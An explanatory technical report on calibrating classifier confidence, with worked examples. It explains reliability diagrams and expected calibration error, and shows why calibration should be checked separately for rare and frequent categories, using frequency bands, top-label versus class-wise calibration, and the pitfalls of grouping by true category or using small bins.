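# Calibration of predicted confidence for rare and frequent categories, and how reliability diagrams show the difference

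## What confidence, calibration and a reliability diagram are

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to one of a fixed list of categories, such as a photograph to a species or an email to "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers also return a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence, which people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated if that reading is correct. Classifiers can be calibrated on average but not for categories that were rare in their training data, and the usual way of checking calibration may not show the difference.

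### From scores to confidence

A neural network that classifies things first computes one raw score for each category, which the literature calls a logit. The score can be any number, positive or negative. Where every item has exactly one right answer, the usual last step is the softmax function. For m categories with scores z₁ to zₘ, it gives category k the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

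The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. The answer is the category with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the answer is "cat" with confidence 0.67. *SIDE* (2025) points out, in explaining why its image classifier does not use softmax, that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged and that each category's probability depends on the scores of all the others.

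That coupling is unsuitable when several answers can be right at once. *Assessing the Difficulty of Classifying ConceptNet Relations in a Multi-Label Classification Setting* (2019) deals with a database of general knowledge in which two concepts can stand in more than one relation to each other. The standard solution is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and convert its score z to a probability with a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 3 gives about 0.95, whatever the other labels' scores are, so two labels can both reach 0.9, or none may reach 0.1. The inverse of the sigmoid is log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of p, so a label's raw score is the log-odds of its predicted probability.

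Neither formula uses any record of how often the classifier has been right. A softmax output has the form of a probability because of the division, and would have it even if the scores were random. Training pushes the scores towards sensible values, but also past them. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explained that once a network gets nearly all its training items right, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence. Larger scores are enough to do this. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the answer. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) makes the same point for softmax scores in general.

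Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's loss on test images rose even though its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Its probabilities were getting worse while it picked the right category more often.

### Calibration and accuracy

Confidence is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers given at confidence p is right:

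P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident at that level if only 65 are correct and underconfident if 90 are. Calibration is defined for groups of predictions because a single answer is either right or wrong.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes three versions of calibration for more than two categories. The most common checks only the probability of the top answer. A stricter version checks the probabilities for each category separately, so that an overestimate for one category cannot make up for an underestimate for another. The strictest requires the whole list of probabilities to be right together. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) shows that the first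 two use the same test, which compares the stated probability of an event, such as "the top answer is right" or "this item is a toad", with how often it happens. The same diagram therefore works for both.

A classifier can be calibrated and still classify poorly. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it is right seven times in ten, but it never identifies a dog or a toad. Any classifier that ignores the item and reports the base rates is also calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that calibration alone does not distinguish such a predictor from the best possible one.

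Some measures of quality mix calibration with the ability to tell categories apart. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the right category, 0 for the rest). *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) splits this score for a toy set of ten items. Of the mean score of 0.71, 0.19 came from miscalibration and 0.52 from giving the same probabilities to items of different categories. A model's Brier score can therefore improve while its calibration gets worse, if the model has become much better at telling categories apart. *Probability calibration*, the guide to the software library scikit-learn, warns of this.

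A calibrated 0.8 is an average over all the items that received 0.8. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes it as a common confusion to believe that 0.8 is also the true probability for each item. Half of the items could have a true probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, and the classifier would still be calibrated. This limit matters more for rare categories.

### Building a reliability diagram

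A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against stated confidence. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so the diagram groups them into bins and shows one point per bin, with the bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that fewer answers were right than the confidence implied, which is overconfidence, and a point above it means underconfidence.

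Pavlovic works through a case small enough to check by hand. A model classifies nine pictures, and its top probabilities fall into three of five equally wide bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Right | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

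The middle point lies a little above the diagonal and the other two lie below it, the last one clearly so. (With two to four predictions behind each point this shows the procedure and nothing about the model.)

The method comes from weather forecasting. In 1920 Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. In his table, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%.

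The way a reliability diagram is drawn affects how it looks. Each point should be plotted at the mean confidence of its bin. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that a point plotted at the centre of the bin can be up to half a bin's width off the diagonal even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of predictions, and 10, 15 or 20 bins are usual. Kängsepp and colleagues report no consensus on which to use, although the choice can change the shape of the diagram drastically. The diagram also doesn't show how many predictions each point represents unless the author adds this, for instance as a histogram underneath.

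Some reliability diagrams show the probability of one particular label on the horizontal axis instead of the confidence in the top answer. For these diagrams, some papers call a classifier underconfident if its probabilities are too close to 0.5, which puts its points below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. In this report, "overconfident" means that the stated number is too high, and "underconfident" means that it is too low.

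The usual summary of the diagram in one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With N predictions in all, and nᵢ predictions, mean confidence cᵢ and share right aᵢ in bin i,

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

For the nine pictures this is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.104. The absolute value bars make every gap count as positive, so a bin above the diagonal cannot cancel one below it. Overconfident and underconfident predictions within the same bin can still cancel, because the calculation averages confidence and accuracy over the bin before taking their difference.

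By this measure, findings about image classifiers have changed over the years. In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that LeNet, a small network of an older design, was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a much deeper and more accurate ResNet was clearly overconfident. For some time the standard summary was that modern networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate models to be worse calibrated. Then Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, reported reliability diagrams that showed underconfidence in more recent designs. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, ConvNeXt got 86.2% right with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, caution that miscalibration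 can take more complicated forms than confidence that is too high, or too low, everywhere.

Hekler and colleagues describe ImageNet's categories as well balanced. Results of this kind apply to classifiers trained on many examples of every category, but in many applications some categories have few examples.

### The long tail and frequency bands

Real-world data sets usually have a few categories with many examples each, called the head, and many categories with few examples each, called the long tail. A data set can be imbalanced without having a long tail, as when fraud detection data has only two categories and one of them is rare. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) calls data long-tailed only if it has far more rare categories than frequent ones and the rare ones together contain a substantial number of items, for example 20% or 60% as many as the head.

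More data does not eliminate rare categories, either. *LVIS* (2019), which introduced a large collection of labelled everyday objects, observes that "annotating more images simply uncovers previously unseen, rare categories".

The largest category in a data set can be hundreds of times the size of the smallest. According to *LIFT+* (2025), iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,500 wildlife photographs, covers 8,142 species with between 2 and 1,000 images each. ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet from which researchers deliberately removed images, has between 5 and 1,280 images per category. The difference is usually summarized by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest category divided by that of the smallest, which is 500 for iNaturalist 2018 and 256 for ImageNet-LT. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) gives imbalance ratios from 10 to more than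 1,000 for real data sets.

With thousands of categories, a separate diagram for each would be unreadable, and most would rest on a handful of predictions. Researchers therefore group categories into frequency bands by their number of training examples. The most common scheme goes back to *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) and has bands of more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still reports its results this way, though its own method only separates head from tail, at 100 images. LVIS uses different limits. *MosaicFusion* (2023) lists them for the 1,203 categories in the first full version of LVIS, of which 337 are rare (1 to 10 images), 461 common (11 to 100) and 405 frequent (more than 100). A category with 15 training images belongs to the tail in the first scheme but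 is "common" in LVIS, so a result for "rare categories" is hard to interpret without knowing which limits were used.

### One point on the diagonal

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions that fall into one bin. Of these, 9,800 are for a frequent category and 200 are for a rare one, and the mean confidence is 0.95 in both groups.

| Predicted category | Predictions | Right | Share right | Wrong answers implied by 0.95 | Wrong answers found |
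|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 9,800 | 9,359 | 95.5% | 490 | 441 |
| Rare | 200 | 140 | 70.0% | 10 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,499 | 95.0% | 500 | 501 |

On an ordinary reliability diagram, this bin is one point, at a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.9499. It looks exactly on the diagonal and adds almost nothing to the ECE. Splitting the same predictions by category frequency gives two points: one for the frequent categories, half a percentage point above the diagonal, and one for the rare categories, 25 points below it. The rare categories have 50 more wrong answers than their confidence implies and the frequent ones have 49 fewer, so the two differences nearly cancel in the pooled bin. Someone who acts on a confidence of 0.95 for a rare category will be wrong 30% of the time, when the confidence implies 5%.

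Errors can offset each other in this way outside rare categories too. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrate*, call this competing bin effects and say it is common in practice. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated for the whole population but wrong for a small group of patients with a certain medical history. Rare and frequent categories are a natural place to look for the effect because they differ so much in size, so a very slight error on the many frequent predictions is enough to offset a large one on the few rare ones.

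The example groups predictions by the category the classifier named, and grouping them by true category would be a different test. It also has 200 rare predictions in a single bin, which is enough to rule out chance as the cause of a 25-point gap, but real data often has far fewer per bin.

The pooled point also doesn't show whether the rare categories are overconfident or underconfident. If all 200 rare predictions and 9,300 of the frequent ones had been right, the point would again sit on the diagonal, but the rare categories would be underconfident. The share of right answers cannot exceed 100%, so confidence of 0.95 can be at most 5 points too low, but it can be up to 95 points too high.

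## Splitting predictions by category frequency

In the last example, splitting the predictions revealed a 25-point gap for rare categories that the pooled point at 0.95 had hidden. Drawing a split diagram requires choosing which property of a prediction determines its group and where to divide the frequency bands. The grouping property matters more, because a bad choice can make a perfectly calibrated classifier appear to have a large calibration error.

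### Three notions of calibration

An ordinary reliability diagram is based on *confidence calibration*, defined as P(answer is right | confidence = q) = q. The condition after the vertical bar means that the share of right answers is computed over all answers given at confidence q, whether their categories are rare or frequent.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that this is the wrong group for someone who has to act on the answer. They imagine a patient who learns that she most likely has disease D, with probability 0.6, and that this number is confidence calibrated. All she can conclude is that, of the patients who heard "0.6" about some disease or other, 60% have the disease they heard about. She wants to know how many of the patients who heard "D, 0.6" have D. A classifier never reports a confidence without a category, so Gupta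 and Ramdas condition on both. For every category k and every value q,

P(answer is right | confidence = q, answer = k) = q

They call this *top-label calibration*. To show how much the two can differ, they construct a population in which half the patients get the answer "disease 1" and half get "disease 2", always with confidence 0.6. The answer "disease 1" is right 20% of the time, and "disease 2" is always right. Overall accuracy is therefore 60%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is 0. But for every patient, the confidence differs by 40 percentage points from the accuracy of the answer they got, so an ECE that also conditions on the answer is 0.4.

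They found a milder version of this in a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories of equal size. Among answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the pooled point lay almost on the diagonal, but answers for one category were right about 20% of the time and answers for another about 90%. Those two figures may come from very few images, since nearly 92% of the test images had a confidence above 0.9, which makes the top bin better evidence. The pooled gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin was about 0.01, but the gap was 0.05 for one category whose answers there made up roughly 8% of all test images.

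The third notion, *class-wise calibration*, uses the probability pₖ that the classifier gives to category k on every item, including the items for which it gave a different answer. For every k and q,

P(true category = k | pₖ = q) = q

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use a medical example to show why the probability of every category should be calibrated. A diagnosis system might assign 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer, and 40% in total to a long list of other conditions. The 10% matters to the patient, but confidence calibration and top-label calibration don't cover it because they assess only the top prediction.

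For softmax outputs, class-wise and top-label calibration are the same test above 0.5, because the probabilities sum to 1 and a category with more than 0.5 must be the top prediction. Below 0.5 the two can differ greatly, because the class-wise diagram also includes every item for which the category was not the top prediction. For a rare category, that is nearly every item.

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, work out which notion implies which. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration, but class-wise calibration implies neither of them, and neither of them implies class-wise calibration. A single reliability diagram is enough to check confidence calibration, while each of the other two needs at least one diagram per category. Resin and colleagues also complain, with good reason, about a "perplexing variety of names". The same words mean different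 things in different papers:

| What the test conditions on | Gupta and Ramdas | Resin and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | confidence calibration | confidence calibration | top-label calibration |
| Confidence and answer | top-label calibration | class-wise confidence calibration | (not used) |
| Probability of each category | class-wise calibration | class-wise calibration | marginal calibration |

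Resin and colleagues use "marginal calibration" for a much weaker property, that the average probability given to a category equals its base rate. From here on, this report uses the names in the column for Gupta and Ramdas.

A diagram split by frequency is a coarser version of top-label calibration. Instead of a single category k, it conditions on a band B of categories:

P(answer is right | confidence = q, answer belongs to B) = q

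Its error lies between the other two. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the ordinary ECE can't exceed the version that conditions on the exact category, since pooling lets opposite gaps cancel. The same argument places the error of a split by bands somewhere between them. (This holds for exact probabilities. With finite test data, smaller groups also add noise, which makes their error look larger.)

*Reliability diagram*, a documentation page for the calibration package calzone, gives an example with only two categories, so it needs no frequency bands. It starts with simulated data on which a classifier is well calibrated, then deletes half the items of category 1 at random. The diagram for top answers hardly changes, but the diagrams for both categories become very bad. Assuming the classifier gave each answer equally often, the two categories' calibration errors offset each other when their answers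 are combined. Of 100 "category 1" answers at 0.8 confidence, the deletion leaves 40 right and 20 wrong, or 67% right. Of 100 "category 0" answers at 0.8, it leaves 80 right and 10 wrong, or 89% right. Together, 120 of the 150 remaining answers are right, which is exactly 80%.

### Why grouping by true category misleads

Splitting a reliability diagram by the true category of each test item gives wrong results, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Researchers routinely split accuracy this way, for example by reporting the fraction of lynxes in the test set that the classifier recognized.

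As an illustration, take a classifier that gives only two kinds of answer:

| Answer | Images | Lynxes | Cats | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lynx", confidence 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| "cat", confidence 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 99% |

It is perfectly calibrated under all three definitions. Answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time and answers at 0.99 are right 99% of the time. The class-wise test also works out, since the 10,000 images with a lynx probability of 0.01 contain 100 lynxes, or 1%. Sorting the same images by what they really show gives a different picture:

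| True category | Images | Right | Share right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 180 | 80 | 44% | 91% |
| Cat | 9,920 | 9,900 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The classifier now seems overconfident by 46 points on lynxes and slightly underconfident on cats, although its probabilities haven't changed. The 100 lynxes that it took for cats each have a confidence of 0.99, which was justified for the whole group of 10,000 images but is far too high for a subset selected because the answer was wrong. In the reliability diagram for this example, the true lynxes give one point at a confidence of 0.8 with 100% right and another at 0.99 with 0% right, because for a true lynx the answer "lynx" is always right and the answer "cat" is always wrong.

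The artefact can also make a rare category look underconfident. If the 10,000 "cat" answers had contained no lynxes and had a confidence of 1, the only true lynxes would be the 80 that the classifier recognized. Those answers are all right but have a confidence of 0.8, so the rare category would look underconfident by 20 points. With 16 missed lynxes and the "cat" confidence lowered to match, the two effects would cancel and the category would look perfectly calibrated. A split by true category therefore mostly measures how many rare items the classifier misses.

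Classifiers fairly often mistake rare categories for frequent ones. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) describes a system that assigns diagnosis codes to medical text. It found a smaller share of the rare code groups than of the frequent ones, and when it got a rare group wrong, it often predicted a frequent one instead.

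Forecasters have known for longer that scoring predictions only on certain outcomes can favor a worse forecast. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that people often judge forecasts only after a disaster, when whoever always predicted calamity looks best. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately 2.5 units too high every time. Over all outcomes, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerated one 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The reversal disappeared when the outcomes were easy to predict, and the same should be true of classifiers that rarely confuse lynxes with cats.

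Their explanation turns on the direction of the conditioning. One can split the joint distribution of forecasts F and outcomes Y in two ways:

P(F, Y) = P(F) × P(Y | F) = P(Y) × P(F | Y)

Calibration concerns P(Y | F), the probability of outcome Y given forecast F. Sorting by outcome examines P(F | Y), the distribution of forecasts given the outcome, and there is no general rule for what this distribution should look like if the forecast is good. Lerch and colleagues conclude that sorting by the forecast is unproblematic and that sorting by the outcome "ought to be avoided". Grouping predictions by the category a classifier names is therefore safe, because that category is part of the forecast, but grouping them by the true category is sorting by outcome.

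*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect this kind of evaluation have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of extreme events. A similar problem can arise when researchers choose between classifiers. The stratified Brier score, widely used for imbalanced data, averages the squared error separately over the items that belong to a category and the items that don't. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) explains the reason for using it with an example of 99 healthy images and one with a disease. A model that always gives the disease a probability of 0 has an excellent ordinary Brier score of 0.01, but its score on the diseased image is 1, the worst possible. However, the score on items that belong to the rare category rewards overestimating that category's probability, since a model that gives it a probability of 1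 on every item gets a perfect 0.

*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) compared ensembles of decision trees on 36 real data sets with two categories each. One method trained on the data in its natural proportions, and three others rebalanced the training data in favour of the minority. The rebalancing methods had significantly better Brier scores on items that truly belonged to the minority, which would normally count as better calibration for the rare category. But reliability diagrams, with the predicted minority probability on the horizontal axis, showed that these methods were worse calibrated. They generally overstated the probability of the minority, while the curve for the method trained on natural proportions was close to the diagonal for 21 of the 36 data sets.

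This affects how far some older findings can be trusted. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, reported that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probabilities for minority classes. They also introduced the stratified Brier score, which can't establish such a claim on its own. The calibrated lynx classifier has a stratified Brier score of 0.56 on true lynxes and 0.001 on true cats. It gives true lynxes an average lynx probability of only 0.36, which could be described as underestimating lynxes, while the table above seems to show that it is overconfident on the same 180 images. Both descriptions are wrong, and a reader who found them in separate papers would think the papers disagreed.

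Scores of this kind remain attractive because researchers can use them to compare results from test sets with different proportions of rare items. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) prove that, within a family of measures related to the Brier score, a measure is unaffected by the base rate exactly when it depends only on the average squared errors within the true positives and within the true negatives. But such a measure cannot also test calibration, because whether "lynx, 0.8" is right 80% of the time depends on how many lynxes there are. If the answer is right in 80 cases out of 100 and half of all lynxes disappear at random, it will be right in 40 cases out of 60, or 67%, while the stratified scores will on average stay the same.

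The 44% is still useful as the classifier's recall for lynxes, the share of real ones that it finds. Someone counting lynxes needs to know that it misses more than half. A calibration diagram grouped by answer doesn't contain that information, because it only covers the 100 images with the answer "lynx". If a classifier never gives that answer, the diagram has no points for lynxes. The class-wise diagram is more complete because it includes the missed lynxes, among the 10,000 images with a lynx probability of 0.01, without sorting images by outcome.

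### Forming the bands

Once each prediction is assigned to a category, the next step is to choose which categories to plot together. Published work groups categories by fixed limits on the number of training examples, splits them into groups with equal shares of the data, or plots a separate diagram for each category.

Image classification studies most often use fixed limits, usually 100 and 20 training images, which divide the categories into "many", "medium" and "few" bands. The advantage is that a band means the same thing in every data set with the same limits. Some researchers use a single limit. Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, call a category "head" if it has at least a threshold number of training examples and "tail" otherwise, and they correct the confidence of the two groups differently. They report that models trained on long-tailed data tend to be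 more overconfident for head categories. Their test sets were mostly balanced, which itself changes how often a prediction of a given category is correct.

The disadvantage of fixed limits is that the bands can differ greatly in size. In LVIS, the rare categories together account for at most 3,370 category-image pairs, while the frequent ones account for more than 40,000. If the test data has the same proportions, the diagram for the rare band has less than a tenth as much data as the one for the frequent band, so its points scatter more.

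Bands with equal shares of the data avoid this. One sorts the categories by frequency and divides the list so that each band covers about the same number of training examples, which gives every diagram a similar amount of data. However, the bands' frequency limits then depend on the data set, so the "rarest fifth" of a large collection may consist of categories that would count as frequent in a small one.

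A separate diagram for each category comes closest to what Gupta and Ramdas ask for and makes banding unnecessary, but it needs far more data than most test sets have. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) describe this problem in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* for CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, all equally common. Dividing its 10,000 test images into five parts for cross-validation leaves 2,000 per part, or about 200 per category. The network's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so most bins contain very few of those 200. Panchenko and colleagues therefore ran their first comparisons on synthetic data with five categories and 30,000 test items.

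Researchers sometimes draw the diagrams anyway when there are very few categories. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) includes them for three types of virus particle, with 310 validation items in all, an average of about a hundred per type and fewer for the least common.

Frequency bands should be based on the number of training examples in each category, not the number of test examples. The training count might explain miscalibration because it reflects how much data the classifier had to learn from, and it is fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Test counts are unusable in a balanced test set, where every category has the same number of items, and noisy in other test sets. For example, a category with a base rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 test items.

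Grouping categories by test count also causes a weaker form of the lynx problem. Every prediction of a category with no true items in the test data is wrong, so a band of "categories with 0 test items" has an accuracy of 0% however good the classifier is. More generally, a category that happens to have more test items than its base rate implies will tend to have more correct predictions too. Bands based on test counts therefore make predictions of apparently rare categories look more overconfident than they are.

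Training counts can understate how many examples of a category a classifier has learned from. They include only labelled examples, but many current classifiers start from a model already trained on a large body of other data. A species with five labelled photographs may also have appeared in thousands of unlabelled photographs in that earlier data.

Using more frequency bands separates more kinds of calibration error but leaves less data for each diagram. With too few bands, opposite errors cancel within a band, as they do in the pooled diagram. Suppose a band of rare species contains 100 predictions of "lynx" at 0.8 confidence, of which 95 are right, and 100 predictions of "marten" at 0.8, of which 65 are right. Together, 160 of the 200 are right, so the band's point lies exactly on the diagonal, even though confidence is 15 points too low for lynx and 15 points too high for marten.

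In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a model that picks one of several options for a given text, on 1,065 synthetic items grouped by question type and number of options. The ECE was 0.073 over all items and 0.143 when averaged over the four groups.

| Group | Items | Mean confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.633 | 68.7% | −0.05 |
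| 11 or more options | 270 | 0.947 | 72.2% | +0.22 |

The other two groups had 89 and 25 items, and their errors could be due to chance. Since the average counts all four groups equally, some of the increase from 0.073 to 0.143 is probably noise from those two, but the opposite signs in the large groups are not noise. Khan and Misri's groups are unrelated to category frequency, which suggests that the property separating overconfident from underconfident predictions may differ from the one used to form the bands. Gupta and Ramdas found errors in different directions for different CIFAR-10 categories, and frequency bands could not have separated these categories because all ten have equal numbers of training images.

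Errors can also cancel within bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that sorting confidences into bins can only lower the measured error, compared with the error at each exact confidence value. In an extreme constructed case, the binned error is 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a network they had already recalibrated had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Each point in a banded diagram averages over all the categories in its band and all the confidences in its bin, so a point on the diagonal means that the average is right. A point clearly off the diagonal, with enough data, proves that some confidences in the group are miscalibrated, because cancellation can't create an error.

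### Tag frequency grouping

The most fully worked-out scheme with equal shares comes from language processing. In *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021) studied taggers, programs that assign a label to each word in a sentence. Their taggers choose from hundreds of tags, a handful of which cover most words. A separate diagram for each tag was impractical because they estimate that a reliable one takes about 1,000 predictions. For a tag on 1% of words, that means a data set of 100,000 words. Pooling all the tags would treat them as if they were all miscalibrated in the same way.

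Their compromise rests on a hypothesis, that tags with similar frequencies in the training data are miscalibrated in similar ways. The method, which they call tag frequency grouping, works as follows:

1. Count how often each tag occurs in the labelled training data, and sort the tags from most to least frequent.
2. Choose a number of groups G, much smaller than the number of tags.
3. Starting with the most frequent tag, add tags to the first group until it contains at least 1/G of all training examples. Then start the next group with the next tag. The last group takes whatever is left.
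4. On the test data, take every probability that the tagger gave to any tag on any word, and discard those below 0.01.
5. Put each remaining probability into the group of its tag, with a 1 if that tag was correct for the word and a 0 if it wasn't.
6. Within each group, sort the probabilities into bins of equal size, and compare the mean probability of each bin with its share of 1s.

To illustrate step 3, suppose there are 45 training examples with tag counts of 18, 9, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and G = 3, so a group is full once it reaches 15 examples. The first tag fills a group alone with its 18 examples, the next two make a group of 16, and the remaining five share a group of 11. Groups can exceed 15 because a tag is never split between groups, and this leaves the last group smaller. Kranzlein and colleagues note that the last group could in theory be much smaller but don't expect this in practice.

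The error of a group 𝒢 with N probabilities in all, and n_b probabilities, mean probability q_b and share correct a_b in bin b, is

error(𝒢) = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) × (q_b − a_b)² )

This is a root-mean-square gap instead of the average absolute gap in the ECE, so it gives more weight to large gaps. Like the ECE, it does not show whether confidence is too high or too low.

Steps 4 and 5 make this a class-wise test. A single word can contribute several probabilities, one for each tag to which the tagger gave at least 0.01. Lower values are excluded because more than 98% of all the probabilities from these taggers were below 0.0001. Such tiny values are nearly always almost right, so including them would have diluted the error of the tags that were real candidates. This selection is legitimate because the probability is known before the outcome. However, when a rare tag was correct and the tagger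 gave it less than 0.01, that case doesn't count against the rare group.

Kranzlein and colleagues applied the method to two taggers for English, with G = 5 and ten bins per group. The first does CCG supertagging, which gives each word a detailed grammatical category, and has 426 tags. It learned from 927,497 words and got 96.1% right on development data. The other, for lexical semantic recognition (LSR), marks word senses and expressions of several words. It has 598 tags, learned from only 44,801 words and got 81.1% right. The errors before any correction were:

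| | CCG supertagging | Lexical semantic recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all tags pooled | .0167 | .0330 |
| Error, most frequent group | .0183 | .0356 |
| Error, rarest group | .0396 | .0553 |
| Tags in most frequent group | 1 | 3 |
| Tags in rarest group | 382 | 302 |
| Probabilities in rarest group | 15,854 | 3,020 |

In both taggers the rarest group had the largest error of the five, about 2.2 times that of the most frequent group for CCG and 1.6 times for LSR. The pooled error was lower than either, so anyone who had looked only at the pooled figure would have underestimated the problem at both ends. The relation with frequency isn't a steady one, however. The lowest error in both cases belonged to the second most frequent group. With around 300 probabilities per bin in the LSR data, chance alone could also produce an error of up to about 0.03, so the CCG figures are the more solid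 ones. (Kranzlein and colleagues went on to fit a separate correction for each group.)

How rare the "rarest" categories are depends on how the groups are made up. In the CCG data, the most frequent group contains only the noun tag, which covers 22.2% of the training words. The rarest group has 382 tags, and the most common of these covers 0.4% of the training words, or roughly 3,700 examples. Image studies usually put categories with more than 100 examples in the "many" group, and by that standard a good part of this rare group would count as frequent. The tagger only knows tags with at least 10 training examples, so the group ranges from 10 examples to several thousand, and its more common tags probably supply most of the probabilities. The error of .0396 may therefore be a poor guide to the error for a tag with 10 examples. In the much smaller LSR data, the corresponding limit is about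 0.1%, or some 45 examples, which is closer to what other studies mean by rare.

Kranzlein and colleagues say they often find models "overconfident with tags seen frequently in the training data" and underconfident with less frequent ones. This observation motivated their method, but they give no figures for it. The errors in the table can't confirm it because they have no sign, so they don't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

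The remark also concerns all probabilities for a tag, not only those of top answers. A tagger might be underconfident about a rare tag at low probabilities, giving it 0.05 on many words where it is correct 10% of the time. In the same test data, it might be overconfident when it chooses that tag, with a confidence of 0.8 but an accuracy of only 60%. A class-wise diagram would show both faults, while a diagram of top answers would show only the overconfidence.

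## Drawing a diagram for a band with few predictions

Splitting a reliability diagram leaves fewer predictions behind each point, so a point can lie far from the diagonal by chance. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a rare category and has predicted it five times, always with confidence 0.95. All five predictions are right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. The other 23% of the time, at least one is wrong, so the share of correct predictions is at most 80% and the point lies at least 15 percentage points below the diagonal. The point can't land on the diagonal, because five predictions only allow shares of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

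With 100 categories of this kind, about 23 would look clearly overconfident and the other 77 slightly underconfident. A list of the "worst" categories would look convincing but reflect only chance.

### Why small bands look worse

The share of right answers among n predictions varies from one test set to the next. If each answer has probability p of being right, the standard deviation of the share, which statisticians call its standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Over many test sets, the gaps of a calibrated bin average out to zero, since some are positive and some negative. The ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so they no longer cancel. The average absolute gap of a calibrated bin is about

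√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the mean distance of a normally distributed value from its centre, measured in standard deviations. For a calibrated bin at a confidence of 0.8, this gives:

| Predictions in the bin | Average absolute gap | Range that covers 95% of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | ±25 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points | ±11 points |
| 200 | 2.3 points | ±5.5 points |
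| 1,000 | 1 point | ±2.5 points |

The normal approximation is rough for ten predictions, but the exact average gap is 9.7 points, so little changes.

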